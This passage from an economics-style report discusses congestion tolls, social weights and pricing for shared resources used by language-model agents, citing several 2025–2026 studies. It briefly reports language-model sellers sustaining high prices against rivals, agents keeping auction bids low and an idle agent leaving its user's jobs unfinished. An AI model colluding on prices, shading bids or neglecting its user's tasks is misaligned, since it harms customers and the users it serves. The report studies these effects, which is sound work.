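| 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
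| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 1.28 | −0.28 | −0.60 |

A toll of 1.28 at every load would leave the resource unused, because a unit is worth only 1. The full external cost is the right toll only above capacity, since use below capacity harms nobody. If the operator can't vary the toll with load, any fixed toll above 0.68 and below 1 makes agents fill the resource to capacity and no further.

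Mumcu and Yilmaz tested social weights on five small models, including Llama 3 8B, with the resource's capacity set at 20. Agents with low weights overloaded the resource most of the time, and overloading fell sharply as the weight, λ, approached 0.85. When they raised the severity to 3 for one model, the drop came near λ = 0.5, as the formula predicts.

The language models in these tests only proposed levels of demand. A formula scored the proposals and picked one, so the models didn't weigh anyone's welfare themselves. The formula measured the agent's own interest only by the amount the agent used and left out its share of the damage, so the tests don't check the exact threshold. The formula also had to estimate what the other agents would do, and Mumcu and Yilmaz expect the method to work less well if these estimates are noisy or late.

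Owners may not want their agents to be considerate. Five agents that equally share a capacity of 20 get 4 units each. If one ignores the others and takes 10, the other four avoid an overload by cutting their use to 2.5 each. The group loses nothing, but the selfish agent's owner gains at the others' expense. Social weights therefore work best when one company runs all the agents. They may also be the only option for a resource that nobody can charge for. Some models, however, gave away test-runner capacity without any such formula.

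### Which failures a toll could fix

The experiments in which groups of language-model agents failed did not include tolls, so we can only infer what a toll would have done. On the two identical roads, a toll would probably not have helped. With 25 agents on each road, each agent adds 1.6 minutes to the trip of each of the other 24, so the marginal-cost toll is 24 · 1.6 = 38.4 minutes on both roads. Because the tolls are equal, they don't affect an agent's choice between the roads.

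A toll that rose with each road's load would not have spread the agents out. At a 47-to-3 split, an agent on the busier road could save 68.8 minutes by switching if no other agent did, and the toll would double that gain. But the agents that received a warning already passed up the saving, and almost all of those without a report switched every morning.

Charging agents different tolls might work. If half the agents paid extra on one road and half on the other, agents that respond to prices would split evenly. But an operator that can do this could just as well tell each agent which road to take.

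In the two-server experiment, self-interest accounted for a loss of only 0.11 jobs, so a perfectly set toll could recover no more than that. The agents lost far more by all choosing the same server, and a higher price there might send them all to the other one.

A price doesn't make an idle agent act either. An agent that did nothing under the overnight token budget already left its own user with unfinished jobs, and a bill for the wasted tokens would add to a loss it was ignoring. A default under which jobs start only after an agent pays for them might help more, because an idle agent would then leave tokens for the others instead of using them up.

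The shared electricity reserve is a better candidate for a toll. Its agents drew too much when demand was high, and a price on each unit would give them an immediate reason to draw less. But they neglected their own future supply as well as the other agents'. Pigou's formula sets the toll equal to the harm to others, so the toll might have to be higher to cover the harm the agents later did to themselves. It would also have to appear in the prompt in a form that the agents acted on.

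### How many tolls when every call has a price

Minimizing the number of tolls made most sense for roads, where each toll needs equipment and enforcement. Software usually meters use already. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes billing by the token as universal among APIs. A provider that counts every call could add a congestion charge to each endpoint by changing its billing software, and it would save little by leaving a few out.

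But metering alone doesn't create a toll, because the provider bills an organization, whose agents may never see the price when they choose an endpoint. Somebody has to bring the price into that decision, which uses tokens. Listing 100 prices at ten tokens each adds 1,000 tokens to a prompt. If 200 agents each make one such decision a minute, the price lists use 200,000 input tokens a minute, or 40% of the standard starting cap for Claude Fable 5.2.

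Longer lists may also lead to worse decisions, because language-model agents are very sensitive to how a prompt presents information. A router like the one Guo and colleagues designed compares the prices itself, which avoids both problems and makes the number of tolls largely unimportant.

**Third-party tools.** A company can add an internal charge when its own agents call another firm's API, but it would need an agreement with that firm to charge the firm's other customers. The methods for finding a small set of tolls can help the company decide which agreements are worth seeking. They also help it avoid the mistake, described earlier, of tolling one endpoint and sending traffic to a free one that is just as congested.

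**Unmetered resources.** Nobody sells places in a shared calendar or the right to edit a shared code repository. Mumcu and Yilmaz give the example of coding agents whose uncoordinated edits cause merge conflicts that somebody has to repair. A toll on edits would require a record of which edits caused which conflicts. An operator has good reason to want few tolls when each one needs its own measuring system.

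**Messages between agents.** Eslami treats each channel between two agents as having its own cost, which includes the tokens used and the risk of passing on an error. Five agents have 10 possible channels and 50 agents have 1,225, so pricing each one separately would be a lot of work. Eslami leaves the problem of choosing agents and channels jointly for later research.

Every toll that varies with load also requires an estimate of how steeply delay on that resource rises with load. This may be routine for a provider with good records, but a company that sees only its own agents' response times has to run experiments for each estimate, and a wrong estimate can make a toll harmful. In software, the difficulty of making these estimates may be a stronger reason to use few tolls than the cost of collecting them.

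### Who sets the toll

Most APIs belong to private firms that want revenue. Knight's private owner charged the right toll only because users had an alternative that never slowed down. An agent that needs a particular model may have no such alternative. A price list doesn't show whether a premium is a toll or a markup. Mistral's 75% premium could reflect the delay to other customers, the cost of spare capacity, extra profit or some mixture. Separating them would take data on the firm's costs and loads.

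*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) simulates a market in which firms sell access to one shared resource, much as several resellers might use the same cloud servers. Customers compare firms by price plus congestion. Each firm's pricing program starts with no information about demand, chooses among prices from 0.05 to 0.95, and learns from the firm's revenue.

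In the main run, two firms settled at a price of 0.15 and three firms at 0.05. When two firms stopped experimenting sooner, they settled at about 0.35. Zai and Berry treat 0.35 as a sign of collusion because it is above the equilibrium price. But users of this resource slow one another down, so a very low price is also harmful. If the cost of congestion equals the total load, the best price is 1/3. The table shows the results under that assumption.

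| Price | How it arises | Load | Total gain | Part that customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three firms | 0.475 | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| 0.15 | Two firms | 0.425 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| 0.35 | Two firms that experiment less | 0.325 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| 0.50 | Firms that maximize joint revenue | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.031 |

Competition among three firms leaves the resource overcrowded because no firm has a reason to charge for congestion they all share. The two firms that keep prices high come close to the right toll by accident, but they take about two thirds of the gain. Customers would prefer the lowest price even though it leads to the most waste. When each firm has its own servers, as large API providers do, private tolls are more likely to be too high.

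Language models may also set prices themselves. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical products. The simulation had no congestion, so any price above cost was pure markup. Standard learning programs mostly drove prices down towards cost. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they competed with each other, saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards cost when agents saw a summary of their own profits and updated their prices only occasionally.

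In mixed markets, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. An operator that lets such an agent set its tolls could therefore end up with tolls that follow a rival's prices and depend little on delay. Publishing the toll formula and the load would let customers check this.

An auction would let the users' agents set the price. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose auctions for allocating resources among agents, possibly in a currency made for the purpose. For instance, if two assistants want the same room for their users, one could give it up for a payment and spend that on a more important request later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable assistants tend to get better deals, so the outcome could depend on which model a user can afford. Agents may also learn to keep their bids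 low, as they did in Yao and colleagues' experiment, and low bids would understate the congestion.

An operator that doesn't sell the resource has less reason to overcharge for it. The Apache foundation, for example, could give its projects equal credit for test runners and charge more credit per minute when the runners are busy. A project that ran fewer builds at busy times would have more credit left, and nobody would profit from setting the price too high.
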